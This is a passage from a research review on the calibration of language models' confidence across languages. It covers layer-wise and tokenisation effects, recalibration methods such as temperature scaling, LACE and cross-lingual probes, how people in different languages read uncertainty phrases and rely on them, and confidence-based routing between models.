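Zhou and colleagues suggest that late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that training mainly in English adapts the last layers to English. They cite earlier studies that found the most language-neutral representations in the late-intermediate layers. They also note that Llama 3.1, whose assistant training was mainly in English, had the largest calibration gap.

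This explanation goes well beyond what the layer measurements show. Aya's developers trained it for many languages, yet its best layers also came before the final one. The paper also cites evidence that later layers adapt to the syntax and word order of each language, which is different from adapting to English. The tuning by Huang and colleagues usually raised ECE more in English than in other languages, so it did not favour English, although they measured only the models' normal output.

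One could test this explanation directly by tuning two copies of the same base model on the same instructions, one copy in English and the other in many languages. If the explanation is right, ECE in languages other than English should rise in the last layers of the English-tuned copy and rise much less in the last layers of the multilingual one.

### Splitting words into tokens

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often one token, while a word in a less common language may need several. This can make an answer's probability too high or too low, depending on how researchers combine the probabilities of its tokens.

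Suppose a model gives the correct name a 30% chance when the name is a single token. If the tokeniser instead splits the name into five pieces, the model may give the first piece 30% and each of the others 99%, because the beginning of the name makes the rest easy to predict. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 29%, almost the same. But many studies use the geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically get low scores. Here it is 78%, which makes the model look far more confident even though it is no surer of the name.

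Multiplication has the opposite weakness. If the model gives each of the five pieces 90%, perhaps because several spellings are acceptable, the product is only 59%. The same answer would look much more certain if it were a single token with 90% probability.

This could explain part of the overconfidence in free-text answers outside English. It cannot directly explain the results on MMMLU and Belebele, because the model's confidence there came from the single letters A, B, C and D in every language. Splitting might still make those questions harder to understand, but that would be an effect of difficulty.

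*Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence* (Galyukshev and Alimova, 2026) studied tokenisation and accuracy in eight Turkic languages, some in two scripts, with English and Russian for comparison. It tested 11 models and looked for features that could predict accuracy without an answer key, but it did not measure calibration.

The number of tokens per word alone explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy when predicting a language left out of the fitting, while each model's average accuracy in the other languages explained 44%. A combination of three features explained 75%: the model's score in English and Russian, how much its entropy varied between questions, and the ratio of variation in token length to the number of tokens per word. Without the entropy feature, the combination still explained 73%, so tokenisation does help predict which languages a model handles well.

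Models were also more uncertain in languages where they were less accurate. Average entropy had a correlation of −0.49 with accuracy across the 154 combinations of model and language. Some of this correlation reflects differences between models, but it fits the evidence that confidence loosely tracks accuracy across languages.

Comparing the same language in two scripts is cleaner, because the questions stay the same while the tokens change. Galyukshev and Alimova found that models were 7.6 points more accurate on Kazakh questions in Cyrillic than on the same questions in Latin letters, while the script made almost no difference in Uyghur. The Belebele results from Zhou and colleagues also include calibration. Besides Arabic, they cover five languages in two scripts, presumably the usual script and the Latin alphabet. The table shows Llama 3.1's results, with the more accurate version first.

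| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67.0% → 57.0% | 14.0% → 4.7% | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| Bengali | 65.5% → 35.2% | 10.1% → 4.9% | 0.73 → 0.60 |
| Nepali | 59.8% → 32.5% | 5.1% → 6.3% | 0.75 → 0.60 |
| Urdu | 59.5% → 41.2% | 19.7% → 4.3% | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Sinhala | 58.8% → 32.2% | 10.3% → 3.8% | 0.73 → 0.59 |

Switching to a less common script reduced accuracy by 10 to 30 points and worsened discrimination in all five languages, with clear declines in Bengali, Nepali and Sinhala. But Llama 3.1's calibration error (ECE) fell in four of the five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation, because the models have probably also seen much less text in the less common script.

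## What improves calibration in languages with little data?

If a model's confidence is generally too high or too low in a language, a developer can correct it without retraining the model, given enough answers in that language that people have marked right or wrong. It is harder to make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because that takes information the original confidence doesn't contain.

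### Temperature scaling

Before a model assigns probabilities to the answer options, it gives each option a raw score. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T. If zₖ is the score of option k, then

probability of option k = e^(zₖ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

A temperature (T) above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the options, and a T below 1 concentrates it on the most likely one. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that developers more often use temperature to control how varied a model's writing is.

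With two options, dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Setting T = 0.5 squares the odds, so it turns 75% back into 90%.

To choose T, a developer needs questions with known answers. The standard method, described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), picks the T that minimises

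loss = −Σ log(probability of the correct option)

Using one temperature T for every language works well only if the model is overconfident in all of them or underconfident in all of them. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of two-option questions in two languages. In the first, it gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 75% right. In the second, it gives every answer 75% confidence and gets 90% right. Calibrating the first language takes T = 2, and calibrating the second takes T = 0.5. If both must share one T, the loss is lowest at about 1.3, which lowers confidence to 85% in the first language and 70% in the second. The overconfidence shrinks from 15 points to 10, but the underconfidence grows from 15 points to 20.

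Zhou and colleagues fitted a single temperature on MMMLU questions in 15 languages. It cut Aya's ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%, as expected for a model that is overconfident in every language. But Llama 3.1's ECE rose from 22.4% to 23.4%, because its calibration errors differ too much between languages, in size and sometimes in direction, for one temperature to correct them all.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can lower some confidences and raise others. It groups answers using the merging procedure described earlier for reliability diagrams, then replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Using one curve for all languages reduced Aya's ECE to 9.2% but Llama 3.1's only to 20.2%. Llama 3.1 was about equally confident in Korean and Swahili but more accurate in Korean, and a single curve can't adjust the same confidence differently for each language.

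Confidence can be corrected separately for each language. Ahuja and colleagues tried this in 2022, fitting one temperature on English data and another on data in the target language. This approach requires labelled answers in every language, and the software has to identify the language of each question.

### What rescaling cannot fix

In the invented language C, a model gives every answer 27% confidence and gets 25% right. Rescaling can lower the confidence to 25%, which improves the Brier score from 0.1879 to 0.1875. But every answer still has the same confidence, so the resolution term stays at zero and AUROC stays at 0.5.

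The same limit applies to any correction that depends only on confidence. Such a correction can change the confidence of a group of equally confident answers or merge it with another group, but it can't separate the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong within a group. Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are more than two options, because it also uses the probabilities of the options the model didn't choose.

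*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible real example from Indonesia. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of labels, on sentences in regional languages such as Acehnese and Javanese. Its ECE was no higher than in Indonesian, but in all three datasets its confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above errors. The researchers measured ranking by the average error rate as a user accepts answers from the most confident to the least. This average also rises when a model makes more mistakes overall, so it may exaggerate how much worse the ranking was.

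In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested similar services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They sent each service 1,000 voice-assistant requests, such as asking the time, in 51 languages. An application could automatically act on answers whose confidence passed a threshold and send the rest to a person.

The expected calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was within two points of its English value in every language. But with a 90% confidence threshold, the application could handle 59% of English requests automatically, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

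The researchers then chose a separate threshold for each language, aiming for 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. This works like rescaling each language separately, since neither changes how the answers rank by confidence. The share of requests the application could handle was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. Lower accuracy in those languages explains some of the difference, and rescaling can't improve accuracy.

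### Training on translated examples

An older approach is to train the model on more languages. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) studied mBERT, XLM-R, mT5, mBART and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which are now mainly of historical interest. A journal published the study in 2026 as *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*.

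The researchers trained the models on English reading questions and tested them on the same set of questions in 12 languages. ECE averaged 7.3% in English and 18.0% in the other languages, ranging from 14.0% in Spanish and Chinese to 21.3% in Hindi.

ECE was higher in languages whose grammar differs more from English, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.77 for the five models. It was lower in languages with more training text, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.72. Grammatical difference was the better predictor for every model, though only narrowly for mBERT and Llama 2. Twelve languages are too few to separate the two influences. Chinese had one of the lowest ECEs despite being very different from English.

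To test translated data, the researchers trained mBERT and mT5 on four sets of questions, with translations into Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Vietnamese.

| Training questions | Average ECE, mBERT | Average ECE, mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,929 in English | 17.8% | 24.1% |
| 59,574 in English | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| The 9,929 in English plus their translations | 5.6% | 22.4% |
| 59,574 different questions divided among the six languages | 5.6% | 21.0% |

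Translated questions helped mBERT far more than the same number of extra English questions, but mT5 improved by about three points at most. In English, however, the extra English questions helped mBERT more, reducing its ECE from 9.9% to 3.7%, whereas its ECE was 10.5% with the mixed languages.

A much smaller set also worked for mBERT. Adding 1,000 questions from five languages to the full English training set reduced its ECE from 16.4% to 5.9%. Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, did equally well when Yang and colleagues fitted it on about 3,000 questions in seven languages. Fitting it on English questions alone still reduced ECE to 6.3%, so one temperature was nearly enough for mBERT, unlike for Llama 3.1.

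Training can help even without examples in the target language, as label smoothing usually did for Yoruba in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

### LACE: choosing layers for each language

Zhou and colleagues developed a correction from their finding that a model's late-intermediate layers are often better calibrated than its last one. They call it LACE, short for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble, and it works as follows:

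1. The model answers labelled questions in one language as usual, and the researcher records the probability that each layer gives to the chosen answer.
2. The researcher calculates each layer's ECE in that language and keeps the layers with a lower ECE than the last one.
3. For a new question in that language, the method averages the probabilities from those layers. If three layers give the chosen answer 40%, 46% and 49%, its confidence is 45%.
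4. A temperature or isotonic curve fitted for that language can then rescale the average.

LACE changes only the confidence, not the answer. The next table shows the results on separate MMMLU questions.

| | Llama 3.1: ECE | Llama 3.1: AUROC | Llama 3.1: Brier score | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 0.230 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 0.205 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
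| LACE with temperature scaling | 4.3% | 0.73 | 0.197 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.69 | 0.205 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE but not the best confidence overall. It halved Llama 3.1's remaining ECE, but it also reduced AUROC and left the Brier score unchanged. AUROC probably fell because many answers received the same confidence, which removed differences that had helped to rank them. Temperature scaling had a slightly higher ECE (4.3% versus 3.1%) but a better Brier score. The difference in ECE means little, since chance alone could produce an ECE of about this size.

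The study gave LACE a separate correction for each language but gave the last layer only one correction for all languages. It lacks an important comparison with a last layer corrected separately for each language. Separate corrections might have fixed much of the last layer's error too, particularly for Aya, whose AUROC did not improve with LACE. Llama 3.1's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, which rescaling could hardly have achieved, so its earlier layers seem to add information. The size of its ECE improvement is less certain because some of the original ECEs conflict with the paper's other figures.

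In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, LACE reduced ECE from 23.5% to 6.1%, and to 2.8% with isotonic regression. However, the best single layer had a higher AUROC (0.85 versus 0.79 for LACE). With isotonic regression, that layer also had a better Brier score (0.138 versus 0.154), despite an ECE of 7.6%. LACE selects layers by ECE, so it can skip a layer that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

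LACE worked less well on questions without answer options. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 on school maths problems (MGSM) and short factual questions (MKQA).

| ECE | MGSM, English | MGSM, other languages | MKQA, English | MKQA, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 14.8% | 38.4% | 15.5% | 25.7% |
| LACE | 18.1% | 19.3% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

LACE halved the error on maths in languages other than English but reduced it by less than five points on factual questions. In English, it raised ECE on both tests. The tests had only 100 questions per language, which the researchers divided between choosing layers and measuring the result. If they used half for each, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE as high as 19% by chance. They averaged over 20 random divisions, which does not remove this bias. The small samples may also explain the increase in English,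 because a layer can look better than the final layer by luck on a few dozen questions.

The need for labels is a serious obstacle in languages with little data. The main experiments used 1,000 labelled questions per language to choose the layers. With 500, the method chose nearly the same layers, with an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap fell to 0.65 with 200 questions and 0.51 with 100. The researchers did not report how much this worsened ECE.

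Labels from a different test help less than labels from the same test. When Zhou and colleagues chose layers using Belebele and applied them to MMMLU without rescaling, Llama 3.1's ECE fell from 22.2% to 15.6%, compared with 6.0% when they chose the layers using MMMLU. Labeling 20% of the questions with the wrong language raised Llama 3.1's ECE only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

### A probe trained in one language

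Kyriakou and colleagues looked for a method that needs no labels in the target language. They trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts from a model's internal vectors whether its answer is right. The probe takes the vector hₗ that each layer produces at the last token of the answer, averages these vectors with learned weights αₗ, and turns the result into a confidence between 0 and 1:

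h = Σ αₗhₗ

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

Training also fits the vector v and the number b, but does not change the language model. If the model's internal states differ between right and wrong answers in similar ways across languages, a probe trained in French should also work in Spanish or Japanese.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in six languages, on MKQA and on exam questions with the answer options removed. The table compares probes trained in French with probes trained in the test language.

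| AUROC on MKQA | French | Spanish | English | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained in French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, trained in the test language | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1, trained in French | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, trained in the test language | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

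In most cases, the French probe's AUROC was at most 0.09 lower than that of the probe trained in the test language. The large exception was Qwen3 in Japanese, where the French probe's AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.87 for the probe trained in Japanese. Qwen3's token probabilities, which require no probe training, did better than the French probe there, with an AUROC of 0.81.

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination declines roughly with distance from the training language, and that transfer works best between closely related languages with the same script. Their results fit this pattern only loosely. With Qwen3, the probe trained in French worked better in Russian than in English, and the probe trained in English reached 0.78 in Japanese, although English is hardly closer to Japanese than French is. With Llama 3.1, the English probe did worst in Japanese, at 0.64, while the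 French probe reached 0.77 there.

Calibration transferred less reliably. Llama 3.1's French probe had an ECE of 11% in French and Russian, but 54% in Spanish and 49% in Japanese. The researchers found that calibration mostly depended on how close the model's accuracy was in the two languages. Accuracy does not explain the high Spanish error, because Llama 3.1 answered 27% of the questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish.

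The Spanish confidences still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, so rescaling could make them much more useful. If the probe was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 78%, compared with an accuracy of 24%. Temperature scaling can lower a yes-or-no probability towards 50% but not below it. Isotonic regression could bring the average confidence down to 24%, but it would need labelled Spanish answers, which the probe was meant to make unnecessary.

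The six languages do not include any with very little text online, so the study does not show that the method works in a language such as Yoruba. The researchers expect the method to transfer less well to languages that are less related to the training language or less common in the model's training data.

### Translating the question

Developers can rarely access a closed model's internal vectors, but they can still translate a question into English before sending it. When Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy in the other 50 languages rose by an average of two to five points, depending on the translation service.

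Confidence also rose after translation. Among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the 90% threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often before translation, and 0.8 to 1.4 points more often afterward. With a separate threshold for each language, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points in the share of requests an application could handle, down from a lead of 17 to 19 points.

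People had translated these requests from English, so translating them back could restore the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched it, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded them. The researchers also tested requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Translating these into English raised average accuracy from 84% to 89% for GPT-6 Luna, from 70% to 92% for Microsoft's model and from 81% to 91% for Perplexity's.

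Higher confidence does not always mean better calibration. After translation, the share of errors among GPT-6 Luna's accepted Swahili answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Translation also can't supply facts that a model lacks, which is probably why it barely helped with the local questions in KoLasSimpleQA. Asking a model to reason in English probably has the same limit, although it improved uncertainty estimates in the tests described earlier.

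### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled answers in the target language | Access to the model | Language identification | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all languages | Not essential | Probabilities | No | Reliability, if errors point the same way |
| Temperature or isotonic curve for each language | Yes | Confidence scores | Yes | Reliability |
| LACE | Yes, about 500 or more | All layers | Yes | Reliability, and resolution in some models |
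| Probe trained in another language | No | All layers | No | Mainly resolution |
| Label smoothing | No | Retraining | No | Reliability; effect on resolution unknown |
| Training on translated questions | Machine translations may be enough | Retraining | No | Accuracy and reliability |
| Translating the question | No | Ordinary use | Usually | Accuracy, and confidence in right answers |

The methods can complement each other. For example, a probe trained in English could rank a model's Hausa answers by how likely they are to be correct, and a few hundred labelled Hausa answers could then correct the level of its confidence. None of these studies tested that combination in a low-resource language.

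The number of labels needed also depends on how much certainty a developer wants. Yao and colleagues looked for thresholds that would keep errors among accepted answers at or below 5%, with 90% confidence in that limit. With 300 labelled requests per language, they found one in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for GPT-6 Luna. With 500, they found one in 87%, 78% and 18%. When they instead chose the threshold that met the 5% target on the labelled requests, without requiring 90% confidence, errors on new requests exceeded the target about half the time, even with 500 labels.

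Researchers can instead use labels to train a small model for the language. Fadli and colleagues found that such classifiers needed more than 500 labelled sentences to match Jev in nine of ten Indonesian regional languages. Combining the two approaches made better use of Jev's imperfect confidence. When the researchers sent the 10% to 30% of sentences on which Jev was least confident to a small model trained for Indonesian languages, the pair did at least as well as either model alone.

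## What does miscalibration mean for people who rely on the answers?

Miscalibration harms people when it leads them to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Whether this happens depends partly on how they interpret the model's expressions of confidence, and a phrase can suggest a different probability once it is translated. A model could therefore be equally accurate in two languages, use matching phrases in both, and still mislead more people in one of them.

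### What "virtually certain" means to different readers

Accountants in many countries have to interpret phrases such as "probable" and "virtually certain" in international accounting standards. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked US and German-speaking accountants what probability each phrase suggested. Some of the German speakers read the phrases in English and others in German translation.

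US accountants took "virtually certain" to mean 92% on average. German speakers put the same English phrase at 86%, but its German translation, "so gut wie sicher", at 92%. In this case, an American reading English and a German reading German would understand roughly the same probability.

They often did not cancel out. The two nationalities differed on nine of 16 English phrases, and Doupnik and Richter report that the German speakers gave lower probabilities for seven of them. Translation had its clearest effect at the ends of the scale, where German phrases suggested more extreme probabilities than their English originals.

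Doupnik and Richter attribute the differences in how people interpreted the English phrases to culture, but the German speakers were also reading a foreign language. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) found that reading in a foreign language can by itself change how people interpret such phrases.

A larger set of languages shows more variation. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, recruited 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants coloured tiles in a grid to match a probability phrase, and chose phrases to describe grids already coloured. For a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 available phrases, while Mandarin speakers used seven. People in all five languages chose similar words for chances above 80%, but agreed less about lower ones.

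Some of these differences come from the translations. The study's translators translated "likely" as "possible" in French and "möglich" (possible) in German, which are weaker claims. A chatbot that translates its own statements of uncertainty could make the same kind of change without anyone noticing.

Speakers of the same language also disagree about what probability phrases mean. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found so much disagreement that it concluded a table converting phrases to percentages was not feasible. It recommends giving a number, either alone or with the phrase.

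### How models word their answers in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* examined how models word their answers and how people react to that wording. Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely use words that express certainty or doubt unless a prompt calls for them, so each prompt included ten solved examples, half with a confident comment, such as "It's definitely D", and half with a doubtful one, such as "I think it might be A".

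Three fluent speakers of each language rated how confident GPT-4o's phrases sounded, from 1 to 7. The researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. They then trained classifiers on the ratings to sort the Llama models' phrases.

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its markers were weak, compared with about 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong markers made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match what linguists have found about how people write and speak in these languages.

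The comparison with English is less reliable than it looks, because GPT-4o often omitted the marker it was instructed to add. It included the marker in 77% of its Japanese answers but only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones. The researchers excluded answers without a marker, so the English and Japanese percentages are based on different sets of questions.

Ratings of equivalent phrases also differ by language. Raters classed "I think it is" as moderate in French and German, but as weak in Japanese ("da to omou"). They classed "it is likely" as moderate in English, but as weak in German ("es ist wahrscheinlich"). Part of the extra hedging in Japanese therefore comes from how Japanese raters judged a very common phrase.

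### How often readers relied on the answers

The researchers then recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For example, a participant saw a question about the capital of Malawi and the start of the AI's reply, "It is most likely…". The participant could either use the AI's response or look up the answer later.

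People relied more on answers with Japanese confidence markers than on answers with English ones, whether the markers were weak, moderate or strong. The same people judged both languages, so the difference can't be because Japanese speakers trust AI more. The researchers suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. If people say "I think" even when they are fairly sure, the phrase is a weak sign of doubt.

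To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied how often people relied on strong phrases by how often strongly worded answers were wrong:

overreliance risk = reliance on strong phrases × error rate of strongly worded answers

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Error rate of strongly worded answers | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
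| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese risk is nearly 1.6 times the English risk. The difference comes more from the error rate, which was 1.32 times as high as in English, than from reliance, which was 1.19 times as high. If people had relied on strong phrases equally often in both languages, the Japanese risk would still have been 9.9%.

For the larger Llama model, the risk was 24% in English, 23% in French, 41% in German and 42% in Japanese. In French, readers' lower reliance offset the model's higher error rate.

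### What the risk figure leaves out

The multiplication combines error rates on exam questions with reliance rates from a different test, which used geography questions that the researchers chose because they were hard. People might rely on a model less, or more, when the question is about medicine or law.

Participants also never saw an answer, only the words that would introduce it. The calculation assumes that people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. Real users can sometimes reject an answer because it looks implausible, and they may be better at this in their first language or on subjects they know.

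The reliance rates are based on few phrases. Each participant saw five strong phrases per language, which gives 225 decisions for Japanese, and a different choice of five might have changed the result. The English rate averages all three bilingual groups, so comparing it with the French rate mixes differences between languages with differences between groups. People who saw both French and English phrases relied on them about equally.

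The risk also applies only to strongly worded answers, which were more common in some languages than in others. Multiplying this risk by the share of GPT-4o's markers that were strong gives the share of all its marked answers that were strongly worded, wrong and likely to be accepted. This share is about 3.1% in English, about 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, where at most 41% of markers were strong. By this measure, German readers may face a greater risk than Japanese readers, but it leaves out wrong answers with weak markers, which Japanese readers were especially likely to accept.

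Answers with no confidence marker may be the bigger problem. People relied on plain statements such as "The answer is…" even more than on phrases expressing strong confidence, and models usually write plain statements unless a prompt asks for something else.

All five languages have plenty of text online, and the models date from 2024. The results are good evidence that readers respond differently to doubt in different languages, but they don't provide current error rates or show what happens in Hausa or Yoruba.

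### Low accuracy or uninformative wording?

If a model's strongly worded answers are often wrong, the model may be often wrong in general, or the strength of its wording may be unrelated to its accuracy. Comparing the error rate of strongly worded answers with that of all answers helps to separate these problems.

| Share of answers that were wrong | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
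| GPT-4o, all answers | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strongly worded | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongly worded | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

In all four languages, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong seven or eight percentage points less often than its answers overall. Its wording was therefore about equally informative in each language, and its strongly worded answers were less reliable outside English mainly because the model was less accurate there. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o left out the marker so often in English.

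In all four languages, the larger Llama model's strongly worded answers were about as likely to be wrong as its answers overall. In German, 66% of both were wrong. A reader who trusted answers worded "I am certain" and checked those worded "it could be" would have done no better than one who chose answers to check at random.

The German results may exaggerate how inaccurate the Llama models were. The smaller model got only 23% right, slightly worse than guessing, but Zhou and colleagues measured 44% for the same model on similar questions translated into German by professionals. The German questions here came from Google Translate, so faulty translation or scoring may be partly responsible for the low score. The English results don't have that problem, and the larger model's strong wording was just as uninformative in English.

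US accountants took "virtually certain" to mean 92%, which gives a rough check on whether the models' strong wording was overconfident. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right 89% of the time in English, 85% in Japanese and 82% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model's were right 64% of the time even in English. GPT-4o's strong English phrases may therefore have been only slightly overconfident, though many readers probably take phrases such as "I'm confident" to mean less than 92%.

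### One threshold for several languages

Software often filters out answers below a certain confidence before users see them. In the invented languages A and B, the model gives half its answers 90% confidence. If an application shows only those answers, 85% of what users see is correct in A and 35% in B. For every 100 questions, seven or eight wrong answers reach users in A, compared with 32 or 33 in B.

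A separate threshold for B wouldn't solve this. The model's other answers in B are right only 25% of the time, so no threshold would give mostly correct answers. The application would need a more accurate model or have to send the questions to a person.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way to save money, in which a small model answers every question and passes the ones where its confidence is low to a larger model. The tests used pairs of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in the small model and 3 to 4 billion in the large one. The questions were in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, and covered reading (Belebele), academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite), and sorting texts by topic (SIB-200).

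The researchers measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the small model's two most likely options. They ranked the questions in all four languages together and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model, so the same threshold applied to every language.

The share of questions sent to the larger model differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the test and the models. The next table shows two of the largest differences.

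| Belebele | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3: accuracy | 72% | 39% | 43% | 41% |
| Small Qwen3: questions passed on | 28% | 55% | 59% | 58% |
| Small Llama 3.2: accuracy | 49% | 30% | 37% | 32% |
| Small Llama 3.2: questions passed on | 42% | 68% | 43% | 48% |

The system can fairly pass on a larger share of questions in some languages than in others. The small Qwen3 model was much more accurate in English, so it makes sense that fewer English questions needed help. The Llama results are harder to justify. The small Llama model was almost equally inaccurate in Bengali and Urdu, but it was more confident in Urdu. Urdu speakers therefore got less help. The system passed on only 48% of the Urdu questions, compared with 68% of the Bengali ones.

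The researchers also tried equal quotas, which send the least confident half of the questions in each language to the larger model. This removed the differences in access and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.7 points in all nine combinations of test and model family. The change was statistically significant in only two combinations. The shared threshold was more accurate in one, and equal quotas were more accurate in the other.

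Equal quotas raised average accuracy by 1.4 points in English and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other three languages. Under the shared threshold, the system had passed on an average of 44% of English questions, the lowest share of the four languages. In five of the nine combinations, equal quotas lowered accuracy in the language where it was already lowest. A developer who wants to help the worst-served language may therefore do better with unequal quotas that favour it.

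Neither policy helps much when confidence is uninformative. On the academic questions, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying answers that the larger model would correct. Passing questions to the larger model at random worked about as well as selecting them by low confidence for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and only slightly worse for Llama 3.2. Even among the fifth of answers the small models were most confident about, 63% to 86% were wrong.

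Hossen and colleagues tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, and no people used the system. They measured who gets access to the larger model and how accurate the final answers are, but not whether users notice or suffer from the difference.

### Do better-calibrated numbers improve decisions?

Percentages avoid the problem of translating phrases, but people may not act on them as a statistician would. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two online experiments with US participants. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers, with small bonuses for good decisions.

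Some participants saw a neural network's original probabilities, and others saw a version corrected with isotonic regression. The correction reduced ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. It had no significant effect on participants' reported trust in the system, and their decisions followed the corrected probabilities about as closely as the original ones.

A different adjustment did have an effect. Prospect theory, a model of decision-making from behavioural economics, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If p is the stated probability, the perceived probability is

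w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans. With this value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. To offset this, they made the calibrated probabilities more extreme, and participants' decisions then followed the predictions more closely.

This doesn't show that people decided better. The researchers measured the correlation between the predictions and people's actions, and that correlation can be high even if every prediction is far too confident. For example, lowering all the probabilities by 20 points would leave it unchanged if people's actions shifted by the same amount. The original errors were also much smaller than the gaps of 30 points or more that some models show outside English, so correcting those gaps might matter more.

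The adjustment also creates a problem for multilingual systems. Nizri and colleagues note that γ can vary with culture, so a number chosen to feel right to Americans might feel wrong to people elsewhere. The adjusted number would also no longer be calibrated, so it would mislead anyone who took it literally.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) found more direct evidence that calibration helps. It showed people quality scores for explanations from models that process images and text, and always labelled the scores as the AI's confidence that the explanation was accurate. People made more correct decisions and relied less on wrong answers when the scores had a lower ECE, and differences in ECE explained about 60% of the variation in both outcomes. But the study compared only four kinds of score, and those with a lower ECE may also have been better at distinguishing good explanations from bad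 ones, which could explain the benefit.

Earlier studies that Nizri and colleagues review also conflict. In one, showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but didn't improve the decisions they made with it. In another, making an AI look more confident than it was improved people's final accuracy, presumably because they had been ignoring good advice. Overstating confidence can help in that situation, but it is dangerous in a language where most of the model's answers are wrong.

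### Health workers using a chatbot in Hindi

People who depend on a chatbot for work may judge its advice by who seems to be speaking. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. Most had a middle-school or high-school education, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model. All the materials were in Hindi.

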